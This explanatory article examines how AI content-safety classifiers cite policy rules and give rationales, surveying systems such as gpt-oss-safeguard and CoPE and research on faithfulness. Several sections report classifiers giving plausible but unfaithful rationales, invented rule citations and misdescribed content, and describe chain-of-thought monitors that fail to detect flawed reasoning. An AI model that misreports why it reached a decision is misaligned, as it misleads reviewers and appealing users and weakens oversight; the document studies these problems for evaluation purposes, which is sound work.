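# Policy-Cited Rationales as Explanations for Automated Content-Safety Decisions

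## Safety classifiers that read a policy and give reasons

A policy-cited rationale is a short text in which a safety classifier names the written rule it has applied and gives a reason why that rule fits the content. A safety classifier is a model that labels a text, an image or a conversation as allowed or not allowed, and its final label is called the verdict. Research papers also call these models guardrails, guard models or safety judges. The written rules make up the policy. An operator, such as a social network, a hobby forum or a company with a chatbot, writes the policy and usually divides it into numbered rules with definitions and exceptions.

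Safety classifiers screen what people post on a platform. With a chatbot, they screen the user's prompt before the chatbot answers it, and the reply before the user sees it. The operator decides what happens after a verdict. The system may block the content, show it to fewer people, or queue it for a human reviewer.

Traditionally, safety classifiers gave a verdict with at most a score or a category name. Newer classifiers can add a policy citation (the number or name of the rule said to apply) and a rationale (the text that states why). Developers present these additions as a gain in transparency, since a moderator or an auditor can now read a reason for the verdict. The value of that reason depends a good deal on how the system generated it, and designs differ in this more than their descriptions suggest.

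### Learning from labels, or reading the rules

To build a classifier, people usually label thousands of pieces of content as safe or unsafe under a policy, then train a model on these examples. As OpenAI notes in *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025), the model is never given the policy itself. It infers the boundary between safe and unsafe content from what the unsafe examples have in common and how they differ from the safe ones. If the labellers followed a rule with an unusual exception, the model learns the exception only as far as the examples show it.

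Classifiers of this kind can be very accurate, and they are fast and cheap to run, which matters when every post has to pass through one. But when the policy changes, someone has to relabel the data and retrain the model. In *AI is Removing Bottlenecks to Effective Content Moderation at Scale*, Willner (2026) says the relabelling alone takes weeks or even months, so enforcement always lags behind the rules. Willner has worked for nearly two decades in trust and safety, as the industry calls this field, and co-founded Zentropi, a company that sells the alternative. He is therefore not a neutral source, but OpenAI, which runs both kinds of classifier, describes the same drawback.

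A policy-reading classifier instead receives the text of the policy along with the content every time it runs, so an operator who wants different rules edits a document. Willner's example is a labeller for requests to undress or sexualise real people in photographs. This was a current problem in January 2026 because Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI, had been fulfilling such requests. A solid first draft took him thirty minutes, and the edge cases took another thirty. He had tested it on only one set of real requests from the social network X and expected somewhat lower accuracy on others.

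Fatehkia, Altinisik and colleagues (2025), in *PAM*, list three difficulties with having a model read the policy afresh for each decision: the model needs training data that covers hard edge cases, it has to process the whole policy on every call, and a complex or ambiguous policy requires a large model that accepts long inputs. Their own system uses language models to turn the policy into training data by writing user questions and then both compliant and violating answers to them. A panel of other models scores each answer from 1 to 5 against a rubric, and a small filter learns from the scores. The filter runs 5 to 100 times faster than models that reason over a policy at run time. This approach makes sense if, as Fatehkia and colleagues assume, most operators have a few policies that seldom change. However, like a conventional classifier, the filter makes its decisions without the policy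 text in its input.

### gpt-oss-safeguard from input to output

The best-documented policy-reading classifier that also gives reasons is gpt-oss-safeguard, which OpenAI released on 29 October 2025. It comes in two sizes, 120b and 20b (billions of parameters), and both are open-weight, so anyone can download and run them. OpenAI made them by further training its general-purpose gpt-oss models. They are the public version of an internal tool called Safety Reasoner, which OpenAI trained by rewarding a model for matching human experts' judgments on policy-labelling tasks. Safety Reasoner checks images and videos while OpenAI's generators are still producing them, and it reviews text in areas such as biology and self-harm. In some launches, safety reasoning has used as much as 16% of total compute.

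An operator begins by writing the policy as a prompt. OpenAI's *User guide for gpt-oss-safeguard*, prepared with the open-source safety organisation ROOST, recommends four parts: instructions, definitions of key terms, criteria for what does and does not violate the policy, and a few short examples close to the line. It recommends a length of 400 to 600 tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one), though the model can handle around 10,000. One of the guide's sample policies covers dangerous challenges among teenagers. It belongs to a set that OpenAI published in March 2026 with *Helping developers build safer AI experiences for teens*. Rule DC0 of this policy allows a user to ask where to buy Benadryl, an allergy medicine. If the user adds that it is for the viral challenge, the question falls under rule DC2, which covers helping someone carry out a dangerous stunt. A classifier that only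 associated the medicine's name with danger would get one of the two wrong.

The operator then puts the policy in the system message, which holds standing instructions, and the content to be judged in the user message. The operator can also set the reasoning effort to low, medium or high. The model first writes a chain of thought, which is working text that goes through the policy, compares borderline readings and reaches a conclusion. It then writes its final output in the format the policy prompt prescribes.

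The guide offers three formats. Suppose a post boasts that the whole school has done the medicine challenge and names a shop that sells the pills cheaply. With the barest format the operator receives one character:

```
1
```

With the second, the label comes with the rule:

```json
{"violation": 1, "policy_category": "DC2.d"}
```

And with the third, the output might look like this:

```json
{
  "violation": 1,
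  "policy_category": "DC2.d",
  "rule_ids": ["DC1.c", "DC2.d"],
  "confidence": "high",
  "rationale": "The post uses peer pressure and tells readers where to buy the pills."
}
```

OpenAI recommends the single character when speed matters more than knowing why, and regards the rule code as a basic form of transparency. It promotes the third format, partly because, it says, a model that has to give a rationale reasons more carefully. With only a code, a reviewer has to consult the policy and work out what in the post could have triggered it, whereas a rationale identifies the feature of the post and so gives the reviewer a specific claim to check, here whether the post names a shop.

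### Two texts that both pass for the explanation

A classifier of this kind produces both a chain of thought and a short rationale in its output, and people call both of them the explanation. OpenAI invites developers to review the chain of thought to understand how the model reaches its decisions. According to the guide, the model will also explain to them why it made a decision, and the explanation most readers of a moderation log will see is the short rationale.

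The chain of thought comes before the verdict. It can be long and has no fixed format. The guide says it takes place in a hidden channel, separate from the visible output. OpenAI's *Technical Report* (2025) on the two models says that training did not directly optimize its wording and that it can contain invented material.

The model writes its rationale after its verdict. The guide tells operators to prompt for a decision and then a brief justification, in one or two sentences or a few bullet points, explicitly without the steps. The output format follows the same order, with the violation field first and the rationale last. Because a language model generates text from left to right, the label is fixed before the rationale begins. The rationale may still be accurate, since the chain of thought precedes both and the model may well summarize it faithfully. But the format doesn't guarantee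 this, and a summary can omit exactly what an auditor would want. For example, if the chain of thought goes back and forth for a paragraph over whether an exception applies, the rationale may well state only the rule that prevailed, in one confident sentence.

The software set-up determines which of the two texts is kept. In the integration the guide describes with Osprey, ROOST's open-source rules engine, the log keeps the policy category and the model's rationale, and the guide does not mention logging the chain of thought. The *gpt-oss-safeguard* page in Mozilla.ai's documentation describes a software wrapper that adds an instruction to end the reply with a single word, VIOLATION or SAFE. The model still writes out its reasoning first, but an operator who stores only that word has no record of the reason for the decision.

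### How often the verdicts are right

OpenAI's main internal test gives a model several policies at once and counts an item as correct only if the model's labels match the reference labels for all of them. The other two columns below show F1 scores on a public moderation dataset that OpenAI released in 2022 and on ToxicChat, a public collection of queries that people sent to an open-source chatbot. F1 combines precision (the share of flagged items that should have been flagged) with recall (the share of items that should have been flagged that the model did flag).

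| Model | Every policy labelled correctly | F1, 2022 moderation set | F1, ToxicChat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety Reasoner (internal) | 52.2% | 82.8% | 81.3% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-120b | 46.3% | 82.9% | 79.3% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-20b | 43.6% | 82.9% | 79.9% |
| gpt-5-thinking | 43.2% | 79.8% | 81.0% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 32.5% | 80.4% | 76.7% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 32.1% | 78.7% | 75.9% |

A score of 46.3% means that the larger model got at least one label wrong on more than half of the items. Its accuracy per policy could be much higher, because an item counts as correct only if every label is correct. A model that labels each policy correctly 90% of the time, with independent errors, gets six out of six right on only 53% of items. OpenAI does not state how many policies each item carried, so outsiders cannot convert the score into accuracy per policy. The comparison between rows is more informative.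 Training on policy-labelling added almost 14 points to the larger gpt-oss model and more than 11 to the smaller, and it put both slightly above gpt-5-thinking, a much stronger general model of the time. Size mattered far less, with under three points between the two safeguard models. On the public sets the differences shrink to a few points, and on ToxicChat the order partly reverses. All three columns grade only labels, so a model could score perfectly while citing the wrong rule or giving a worthless reason.

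OpenAI acknowledges two limits of gpt-oss-safeguard. Classifiers trained on tens of thousands of good labels can still outperform it at the task they were built for, so a team with a stable, high-stakes category may do better by training one. The reasoning also takes too much time and computing power to run on everything a platform carries. OpenAI therefore uses small, fast classifiers, tuned to miss as little as possible, to pick out content that falls within a risky area, and runs Safety Reasoner only on that content. In some cases Safety Reasoner runs in the background while the user carries on, and can intervene later.

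In the cascade, content that passes the first filter never reaches the model that writes rationales. If that filter misses a threat, the cascade produces no rationale to examine, only a score from a model that doesn't take the policy as input.

### Reading the policy and giving reasons are separate abilities

A classifier can be designed to follow a written policy without giving reasons, or to give reasons without consulting a policy. Zentropi's CoPE (Content Policy Evaluator), for example, takes any policy and a piece of text and returns a single token, 0 or 1. In *CoPE*, Chakrabarti, Willner and colleagues (2025) describe training it on "contradictory examples", in which the same post is labelled 1 under a strict policy and 0 under a lenient one. The model therefore has to use the text of the policy, because a general sense of what looks offensive can't produce both labels. It has 9 billion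 parameters and answers in under a fifth of a second. On Zentropi's own hate-speech test it reached an F1 of 91%, against 87% for OpenAI's much larger GPT-4o, but on harassment it reached only 73%. The method also needs policies clear enough that people applying them independently nearly always agree, which excludes a fair amount of what platforms would like to prohibit.

The successor, CoPE-B-A4B, came out in May 2026 and works the same way. ROOST tested it and confirmed that it classifies in one pass, outputting a single binary token with no reasoning chain. Zentropi's model card, *CoPE-B-A4B*, reports an average F1 of 0.81 over seven kinds of harm, against 0.75 for gpt-oss-safeguard-20b. This lead should be discounted somewhat because Zentropi wrote the test policies and relabelled the content itself. Nearly all of the lead also comes from two categories, toxic speech and violence, and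 gpt-oss-safeguard-20b is ahead on sexual content, 0.90 to 0.81. Even so, the comparison doesn't support the idea that a classifier must reason in writing to apply a policy well.

The operator gives up any account of the individual case and can show someone who appeals only the policy and the model's one-digit output. A 1 from CoPE-B-A4B means that at least one of the policy's labels applies, but the operator can't tell which without running the rules one at a time.

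Classifiers that give reasons without reading a platform's policy are just as common as those that read a policy without giving reasons. *OMNIGUARD* (Zhu, Wen and colleagues, 2025) presents a classifier for text, images, video and audio that uses a predefined list of categories to return a label, the violated categories and a written critique of the content. It gives reasons at length, but they refer to the developers' categories of harm, so a platform with its own rules would have to translate them. The survey table in *CoPE*, by Chakrabarti and colleagues, shows that the two features rarely appeared together in 2025. Of the eleven moderation systems compared, three took a full policy as input: gpt-oss-safeguard, IBM's Granite Guardian and a research model called STAND-Guard. Of these, only gpt-oss-safeguard wrote out its reasoning. Two others, GuardReasoner and SafetyAnalyst, produced reasoning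 but did not accept a new policy at run time.

### What the classifiers of 2026 put out

Since then, it has become normal for safety classifiers to read the operator's policy. ROOST observes that the vast majority of open-weight safety models released to developers in 2026 can adapt to one. Whether the model writes reasons has become a setting, largely because a call costs more when the model generates more text. The new models also differ in where they place the reasons relative to the verdict.

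Some classifiers give the verdict before the explanation. *YuFeng-XGuard* (2026), from Alibaba, describes a model whose first token is the risk category, and the probability of that token serves as a confidence score. The operator can stop there or let the model go on to explain, an order its developers call classify-then-explain. Operators can also add new categories or redefine the built-in ones in the prompt. Because the model produces the label first, asking for an explanation does not change it.

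NVIDIA's *Nemotron 3.5 Content Safety Model* (2026) uses the opposite order. It can write a reasoning trace about a custom policy before giving the labels, or skip the trace. Neither mode scores consistently better in the published results. On one set of custom policies, the trace raised the score for a game-development policy from 0.72 to 0.83 and lowered the score for a film-production policy from 0.86 to 0.73. The model card includes a sample trace for a user's question about supplements for lowering cholesterol. A few short sentences say that the policy allows general health advice, but most of the trace is about which lines the output format requires. A reader can find the reason for the decision, but has to separate it from the discussion of formatting.

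*SingGuard* (2026) describes a model from Ant Group that reads a policy and gives reasons for its decisions. In slow mode, the model gives a provisional label, marks each active rule as hit, not hit or not applicable, and then issues a final answer that may overturn the first label. In fast mode, it returns only the label and the title of the rule. In hybrid mode, it stops after the first label if it is confident enough and reasons only if it is not. An operator using hybrid mode would have detailed reasons for the doubtful cases but none for the confident ones, including those the model got wrong.

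*LPG* (2026) proposes a guard model that reads the policy but replaces the long written deliberation with a short "latent" one, carried out in the network's internal states instead of in words. This is meant to keep the benefit of reasoning through the policy without the delay, but it leaves much less for a person to read.

AdaGuard, from September 2026, is the most recent of these systems and returns to full sentences. It reads a policy of 1 to 100 rules and judges the records of AI agents, programs that carry out tasks with tools such as e-mail or databases. The same successfully sent e-mail can violate one policy and be acceptable under another. AdaGuard writes one overall analysis, then lists the codes of all the violated rules, or NR if there are none. Feng, Ding and colleagues (2026) state in *AdaGuard* that neither the analyses they trained it on nor the ones it generates are a verified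 account of the model's internal computation.

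## Justifying a decision and explaining how it was made

A rationale can give a good reason for a verdict without describing how the model reached it. The same rationale may therefore serve one reader well and mislead another, depending on what each needs. A user appealing a removal wants a justification, meaning grounds in the policy that support the verdict. An engineer repairing the classifier wants a causal explanation, meaning the factors that produced the verdict. Someone deciding how to word their next post wants a general pattern for predicting how the classifier will treat a case it hasn't seen yet.

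Suppose a forum's rule 4 forbids describing a group of people as less than human, but allows users to quote such language in order to condemn it. A user writes that a man on the bus called refugees vermin and that nobody should put up with that kind of talk. The forum's classifier removes the post, cites rule 4 and gives this rationale: "The post describes refugees as vermin, which denies their humanity." In fact the classifier removes any post that has the word "vermin" next to the name of a group, whatever else the post contains.

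The rationale fails as a justification because rule 4 explicitly allows what the user did. As a causal explanation, it is half right at best, because the word triggered the removal but what the post claimed about refugees played no part. It would also mislead anyone who used it to predict other cases. They would expect the forum to remove a post calling refugees "an infestation", but the classifier leaves it up. They would also expect the forum to allow a clearly marked quotation in a post about wartime propaganda, but the classifier removes it.

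### Plausibility and faithfulness

The rationale still reads well, and a moderator with a long queue would probably accept it. In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) use "plausibility" for how convincing an explanation is to people, and "faithfulness" for how accurately it reflects the model's true reasoning process. They didn't invent either term, but they argued that researchers kept confusing the two and should measure them separately.

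An explanation can be plausible without being faithful, and vice versa. Jacovi and Goldberg's example is a text generator that learns from human-written explanations and then supplies explanations for another model's decisions. It learns what a good explanation looks like, but nothing in its training ties the text to the decision. They think a plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst case. They imagine a judge who sees a prediction that a defendant will reoffend and mistakes the accompanying explanation for the model's actual reasoning. A less convincing explanation might have made the judge more cautious.

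Jacovi and Goldberg draw two practical conclusions that apply to moderation. First, people can't rate an explanation's faithfulness by reading it, because they would need to know how the model works, and anyone who knew that wouldn't need the explanation. If an operator asks moderators to score rationales, the scores measure plausibility. Second, an explanation can help its users without being faithful. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random meaningful words when the model is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users soon trust the sensible-looking highlights and make better decisions, although the highlights have nothing to do with the model's reasoning. Similarly, a classifier whose rationales became muddled whenever it made a mistake would greatly help moderators.

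They also want researchers to treat faithfulness as a matter of degree. Any explanation simplifies, so a critic can always find some input where it doesn't match what the model did. It is more useful to ask how faithful the explanations are for a given task or kind of input. For example, a classifier's rationales might be reliable on spam but unreliable on quoted slurs.

The definition of faithfulness has held up better than the methods for measuring it. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), a thesis, still uses the definition and describes faithfulness as an open validation problem. Nobody can observe a model's decision process directly, so researchers rely on indirect tests, which rest on different assumptions and can give different results.

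### Prediction as a measure of a good explanation

One such test turns the predictive role of a reason into a number. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, start from the principle that a faithful explanation should help an observer predict what the model will do on related inputs. They give a second model, the predictor, a question, the first model's answer and a slightly different question. The predictor guesses how the first model will answer the new question, once without seeing its explanation and once with it. The score is the share of the possible improvement that the explanation delivers:

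score = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) ÷ (1 − accuracy without)

If predictors are right 70% of the time without the explanation and 79% with it, the score is 0.09 ÷ 0.30, or 30%. Mayne and colleagues tested 18 models on 7,000 pairs of questions, such as whether a patient has heart disease or an employee is about to resign. The questions in most pairs differed in one or two details. Scores ranged from 11% to 37%, so every model's explanations gave some information about its behaviour. A model's own explanations also helped predictors more than explanations from other models that had given the same answer, even when those models were stronger. This suggests that a model has some access to its own workings that an outsider lacks.

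But for 5–15% of pairs, depending on the model, the explanation led all five predictors to the wrong answer. In one case, a car could go straight and kill four men, or swerve and kill four women. GPT-5.2 chose to go straight, explaining that with equal numbers it would follow the principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the sexes, it swerved and killed the men. Many ethicists would accept that principle as a justification for the first choice, but for predicting the second it was worse than no explanation.

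These were yes-or-no questions about patients, employees and traffic accidents, and the scores may not carry over to moderation. A rationale can also help people predict decisions without identifying what caused them. If posts that contain the slur usually have a hostile tone, a rationale that mentions the tone will help people predict removals even if the tone had no effect on the classifier. *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026) uses the same kind of test only to measure how useful explanations are.

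### The argument for requiring citations

The case for making classifiers cite their rules promises both transparency and an easier check on mistakes. To deliver both, it needs five premises:

1. The cited rule applies to the content.
2. The verdict follows from the rationale.
3. The verdict depends on the policy.
4. The rationale reports what produced the verdict.
5. A reader can use the rationale to find errors.

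Therefore the decision is transparent and checkable.

Premise 1, grounding, requires that the rule exist in the policy and apply to the content in the way the rationale claims. In the bus example, the rule exists, but its exception covers the post, so the premise is false. Premise 2, entailment, holds because rule 4 would require removal if the user really had described refugees as vermin. The verdict therefore follows from the rationale as stated, even though the rationale misdescribes the post.

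Premise 3 requires policy dependence, which means the verdict should change when the policy's meaning changes, but not when only its wording does. An operator could test this by deleting or reversing rule 4. The slur classifier would still remove the post, so the premise fails. Premise 4, faithfulness, also fails.

Premise 5, however, partly holds. A moderator who has the post and the policy can look up rule 4, find the exception and restore the post within a minute. The rationale helps by pointing to the right rule, although it is wrong about the post and gives a false impression of what the classifier did. A fully faithful rationale would be that the word "vermin" appears next to the name of a group. An engineer would much prefer this rationale, but it doesn't justify the decision, because rule 4 doesn't ban particular words.

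The two halves of the conclusion therefore rest on different premises. A decision is checkable if readers can compare the reason with the policy and the content. This requires premise 5 and a rationale that makes a definite claim on premises 1 and 2, so that readers can discover when it is false. Transparency about how the system decides requires premises 3 and 4.

### Judging a reason on its merits

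For an appeal, it may be enough that the stated reasons can be checked. Courts have long worked on roughly that basis. In *Judicial Sincerity*, Schwartzman (2008) quotes the legal philosopher Martin Golding, who thought it would be unfortunate if a judge did not believe the reasons in an opinion, but irrelevant to whether the decision was justifiable. Whether it is justifiable depends on how well the judge has reasoned it, and if the law supports the ruling, the judge's motives don't change that.

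This view fits what many lawyers already believe about judicial opinions. Schauer (2009), in *Thinking Like a Lawyer*, describes the Legal Realists, an American school of legal thought, who held that judges often sense the right outcome first and look for legal support afterwards. On this account, an opinion justifies the decision without reporting the judge's thinking. Schauer thinks the importance of judicial candour is substantially exaggerated as long as opinions work this way.

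A merits-only approach would also excuse a post-hoc rationale, written to fit a verdict already reached by other means. *How do judges use large language models?* (Liu and Li, 2025) describes a court in Shenzhen that already works this way. The judges make an initial decision, a language model generates reasoning to support it, and the judges revise the text. A defender of the merits-only view would say that if the finished reasoning is sound, the parties have no grounds to complain that it came after the decision. Similarly, the user whose bus post disappeared needs someone to read rule 4 properly, and she can win her appeal without learning that the classifier reacted to one word.

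Some evidence also suggests that having to give reasons improves decisions. A study described on Bar-Ilan University's *Judicial Decision Making* page found that judges who wrote justifications kept closer to formal legal norms and relied less on their own sense of fairness. *Does Reason Writing Reduce Decision Bias?* (Liu, 2018) reports experiments in which Chinese judges who wrote down their reasons before deciding were significantly less affected by a biasing stimulus. A compulsory period of reflection had a similar effect, but delegating the writing, as judges do when clerks draft their opinions, reinforced the bias. If something similar holds for classifiers, the benefit would come from writing reasons before the verdict, since explaining a label afterwards is more like delegating the writing.

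### What a review on the merits leaves out

Good reasons become a problem when something else decided the case. In *Justice Is Less Blind, and Less Legalistic, than We Thought*, Spamann and Klöhn (2016) gave US federal judges 55 minutes to decide a real appeal from an international tribunal. They varied a weak precedent and some legally irrelevant characteristics of the defendant. The precedent had no detectable effect, while the rate at which judges upheld the ruling differed by 45 percent between the two defendants. The judges' written reasons discussed the precedent, other legal considerations and policy, but not the defendant's characteristics. In *Judges in the Lab*, a larger experiment with 299 judges from seven countries, Spamann et al. (2021) again found that the precedent had barely any effect, and they estimated that its effect was smaller than that of the irrelevant characteristics.

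Each of these opinions, read alone, would have looked like ordinary legal argument with no sign of bias. The researchers could detect the bias only by changing the defendant, keeping the law the same and comparing the results. This is a counterfactual test, which changes one thing to see whether the decision changes as the stated reason implies. An appeal court also can't assume that biased decisions will have weak reasons. In experiments with serving Chinese judges, Liu and Li (2019, *Legal Techniques for Rationalizing Biased Judicial Decisions*) found that judges may use a range of legal techniques to rationalise a biased decision.

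The slur classifier has the same problem, as three posts on the forum show.

| Post | Under rule 4 | What the classifier does | What a reviewer finds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quotes "vermin" to condemn it | Allowed | Removes it, citing rule 4 | A mistake, which an appeal can correct |
| Calls refugees vermin | Forbidden | Removes it, citing rule 4 | A correct verdict and a sound reason |
| Calls refugees "an infestation" | Forbidden | Leaves it up | Nothing, unless someone reports the post |

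The second post is the most misleading case. Its rationale is grounded and supports the verdict, but the classifier reached that verdict in the same way it reached the mistaken ones on the other two posts. A reviewer who judges the decision on its merits will find no fault with it. Meanwhile, refugees who report abuse against themselves keep losing their posts, and a moderator who restores these posts one at a time has no particular reason to suspect a common cause.

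Prediction becomes harder for a related reason. Schauer, who made the same point in his 1995 article *Giving Reasons*, observes that a reason is almost always broader than the decision it supports. Someone who carries an umbrella because rain is forecast implies that he will carry one whenever rain is forecast. A court that gives a reason likewise takes a position on cases it hasn't heard, which Schauer compares to making a promise. The court can still break that promise. In *Shelley v. Kraemer*, the US Supreme Court held that a court's enforcement of a racially restrictive property covenant counted as state action, but it declined to follow that reasoning in later cases. Lawyers quote a court's words back to it, though, so departing from them requires some explanation.

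A classifier's rationale, like a legal reason, is stated in general terms, but nothing binds the classifier to apply it to later posts. A policy-reading classifier receives the policy and the post to be judged, but normally no record of its earlier rationales. Users who treat those rationales as precedents are therefore assuming a consistency that nobody promised.

Schwartzman himself rejects Golding's conclusion. He accepts that a judge can justify a decision with reasons she doesn't believe, but thinks judges are more likely to give adequate reasons when they believe them. He adds that the public can't challenge the actual grounds of a decision if the judge conceals them. He therefore wants judges to be sincere, meaning that they intend to say what they believe. Sincerity is a weaker requirement than faithfulness. The judges in Spamann and Klöhn's experiment may have been sincere but unaware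 of how the defendant had affected them.

Requiring faithful explanations from a classifier therefore holds it to a higher standard than the law sets for judges. This seems reasonable because one classifier may decide millions of cases, so a hidden flaw repeats on a scale no single judge could match. An operator can also rerun the classifier on altered posts as often as it likes, while nobody can replay a judge's past cases with a different defendant.

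### Evidence for faithfulness and evidence for monitoring

If one of premises 4 and 5 can be true while the other is false, each needs its own test. *Chain-of-Thought Oversight Requires Separate Evidence for Faithfulness and Monitorability* (Li, Ma and colleagues, 2026) makes this argument about the text that reasoning models write as they work through a problem. In the paper's definition, a step in that text is faithful when the model's internal computation encodes the step's content and that encoding helps cause the output. A behaviour is monitorable when a particular monitor, human or automated, can detect it in new cases more accurately than a simple baseline.

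In their first study, DeepSeek-14B analysed computer code for security flaws, and the researchers looked for a pattern in its internal activations that corresponded to identifying a vulnerability. Suppressing this pattern changed the model's verdict in 15 of 59 cases, while suppressing random patterns changed it in 5 to 11. The researchers then gave a jury of three OpenAI models the code, the reasoning, the final answer and the reference answer, and had it grade each analysis as correct, partially correct or incorrect. The jury's grades were right 42% of the time, but always giving the most common grade would have been right 53% of the time. In one case, all three models approved a claim that null characters would cause a memory overflow. Two human experts rejected the claim as technically wrong.

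In the second study, the researchers added a false hint to factual questions, stating that an expert endorsed a particular wrong answer. A GPT-5.4 monitor correctly identified whether the hint had changed the answer in each of the 22 test cases. All seven attempts to find a compact place in the network where the hint took effect failed. About 73% of the reasoning texts in the selected cases mentioned the hint, but this doesn't establish that the hint acted in the way the texts describe.

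Both demonstrations have weaknesses. In the first study, the effect on verdicts narrowly misses the usual threshold for statistical significance (p = 0.051), and Li and colleagues don't regard it as full proof that the reasoning was faithful. In the second, a rule that looked only at the final answer also scored 22 out of 22, so the monitor could have done as well without the reasoning. The conceptual point is still sound. An unfaithful rationale helps the moderator who restores the bus post find an error, while a moderator who doesn't know a new coded slur might read a faithful rationale and be unable to tell whether it is right.

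Li and colleagues expect better models to make better monitors, and mention GPT-6 and Claude Opus 5.5 as likely improvements on their jury. But they argue that a stronger monitor would not establish faithfulness, because it might succeed by using only the answer. Their experiments cover only raw reasoning and internal activations. A short rationale written for users is further removed from the computation, and they warn that each step of summarising or polishing can lose information or add distortions.

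One proposal is that anyone who makes a claim about a model's reasoning should attach a "licensing statement". The statement names the property claimed and the text examined, and marks each link between the model, its reasoning, its output and the monitor as supported, unsupported or assumed. The forum's operator could fill one in for the rationales. If trials showed that moderators caught more wrongful removals with the rationales than without them, the operator would be entitled to use them for that purpose. But the link from the model to the rationale would still be unsupported, so the operator could not present the rationales to users as an account of why the classifier removed their posts.

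## Whether the cited rule applies and the verdict follows

A reader can check grounding and entailment without rerunning the classifier. Checking grounding requires comparing the rationale with the policy and the content, while checking entailment requires only the rationale and the verdict. The previous section's forum, whose rule 4 bans dehumanising a group unless the user is quoting to condemn, illustrates the main ways each can fail.

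| What goes wrong | Example on the forum | Property that fails |
|---|---|---|
| The rule is invented | The classifier removes a complaint about taxes under "rule 9, political content", but the policy has eight rules | Grounding |
| A real rule is misapplied | It removes a post calling one politician a rat under rule 4, which protects only groups | Grounding |
| The content is misdescribed | It says the bus post "describes refugees as vermin", when the user was condemning that language | Grounding |
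| Harm is recognised but labelled safe | It says a post dehumanises refugees, then allows it | Entailment |
| A benign reading is labelled unsafe | It says the user quotes an insult to condemn it, then removes the post | Entailment |

*Escaping the Agreement Trap* (2026), a paper on AI systems that apply rules, sets a stricter standard that covers both properties. It counts a decision as defensible only if someone can derive it from the content, the explicit rules and the community's precedents, with no added premises. Entailment alone is a much weaker standard, because it only requires the verdict to follow from what the rationale mentions. If the rationale omits an exception, the verdict can follow from the reasons given and still be wrong under the policy. *RuleSafe-VL* (2026), a benchmark for moderating images with text, therefore separates two questions about the policy itself: whether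 a rule's condition is met in the case, and whether the rules that apply lead to a single outcome.

### Naming the right rule

Classifiers are less accurate at naming the right rule than at reaching the right verdict. *GSPR* (Li, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) tested GPT-5 on four publicly available safety datasets. GPT-5 gave the correct safe or unsafe label for 84.8% of items on average, but the correct category of harm for only 75.4%.

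The rules of real communities are harder still. *Benchmarking System One Models in Online Moderation* (2026) reports results on PluRule, a set of Reddit discussions in which a model must decide whether a comment breaks a rule and, if so, which one. Half the comments break no rule, so a program that always answers "no rules broken" scores 50%. Given all of a community's rules, the model Jev-compact scored 53.6%. It named the exact rule for 43.9% of the violations and cleared 63.2% of the acceptable comments. Given a shorter, retrieved list of rules, it scored 58.2%, but only because it flagged fewer comments. It cleared 87.6% of the acceptable comments but named the right rule for only 28.7% of the violations.

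Sometimes people can't agree on the right rule either. In *Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?*, Majumdar, Paul and colleagues (2026) divided the moderation policy of the social network Bluesky into 177 rules. They asked several models to label posts, briefly justify the labels and quote supporting excerpts from the policy. Google's gemma4 never cited 50.3% of the rules, and Alibaba's qwen3.5 never cited 47.5%. This may be harmless, since about half of the rules state general principles. More interestingly, when gemma4 called a post rude and qwen3.5 called it safe, gemma4 tended to cite the definition of rudeness and qwen3.5 tended to cite the exceptions, both of which were relevant parts of the policy.

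Two of the researchers then judged which model had the better policy support in each disagreement between the models. Their agreement was only fair, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.25 (0 means no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement). The team's kappa had been 0.81 when it labelled posts as safe or unsafe. Some drop was likely because disputed posts are bound to be harder, but a grounding score for such posts still depends a good deal on who assigns it.

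An invented rule number should be the easiest failure to catch, because software can look the number up. It is harder to notice when a model cites a real rule but reasons from something the rule doesn't contain. OpenAI warns that gpt-oss-safeguard's chain of thought can include language that reflects neither the policy it received nor OpenAI's own standard policies. For example, an operator might deliberately permit insults against politicians, and the model might still reason from a general idea of harassment that includes such insults. OpenAI accepts this risk in order to leave the chain of thought's wording untrained, so that people can see how the model reasons about a policy.

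OpenAI gives no rate for this failure. The hallucination tests in its technical report cover general knowledge and facts about public figures, and the models take them without web access. The larger safeguard model answered 82% of the general questions incorrectly, but this is weak evidence of how often it misstates a policy in its prompt.

### Describing the content correctly

A classifier that judges images can also be wrong about what the picture shows. Wang, Zhao and colleagues measured this in *When Safety Rationales Hallucinate* (November 2026), using four collections of memes, about COVID-19, US politics, women and the LGBTQ+ Pride movement. A language model broke each rationale into small factual claims, such as that a man is holding a bottle, and left out opinions and speculation. A vision model then checked each claim against the image. The score is the share of claims that the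 image supports.

The researchers first gave Qwen2.5-VL-7B, an open model with 7 billion parameters, a plain prompt to describe the meme, reason about it and decide. Across four collections, the image supported between 73% and 81% of the model's claims. The 32-billion-parameter version did slightly worse on all four. Errors were more common for attributes and relations, such as colours, counts and who is doing what to whom, than for whether something was in the picture.

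More accurate verdicts often came with less accurate descriptions. One method, U-CoT+, converts the meme into a text description and then reasons over the text. On the COVID-19 memes, it raised the larger model's accuracy from 60.5% to 72.6%, but the share of supported claims fell from 69.1% to 59.1%.

Wang, Zhao and colleagues next checked whether rationales without visual errors gave the right reason for the harm. A judge model extracted the target, type or stance from the rationale alone, and the researchers compared it with the dataset's annotation. When Qwen3-8B-VL correctly flagged a meme from the Pride collection, its rationale failed to match the annotated stance about 45% of the time. In the collection about women, its rationale failed to match the annotated type of misogyny about 16% of the time. Some of these mismatches may be reasonable alternative readings of a meme, but an accuracy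 test would have counted them all as successes.

To improve grounding, the researchers trained the 7-billion-parameter model by reinforcement learning and let it crop and enlarge parts of the image. Each meme had a reference rationale written without these tools. The model received a bonus if its rationale had a clearly larger share of supported claims than the reference, and a penalty if the share was clearly smaller. The image supported 94% to 98% of the trained model's claims. Its verdicts were about as accurate as those of Thyme, a strong rival that also uses image tools.

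The models' explanations of harm improved less evenly. The study's attribution score, which combines three kinds of error about why a meme is harmful or benign, rose from 75.9 to 86.0 on memes about women, but only from 76.6 to 76.8 on memes about US politics. A model can evidently learn to describe a picture accurately without learning much about whom the meme attacks.

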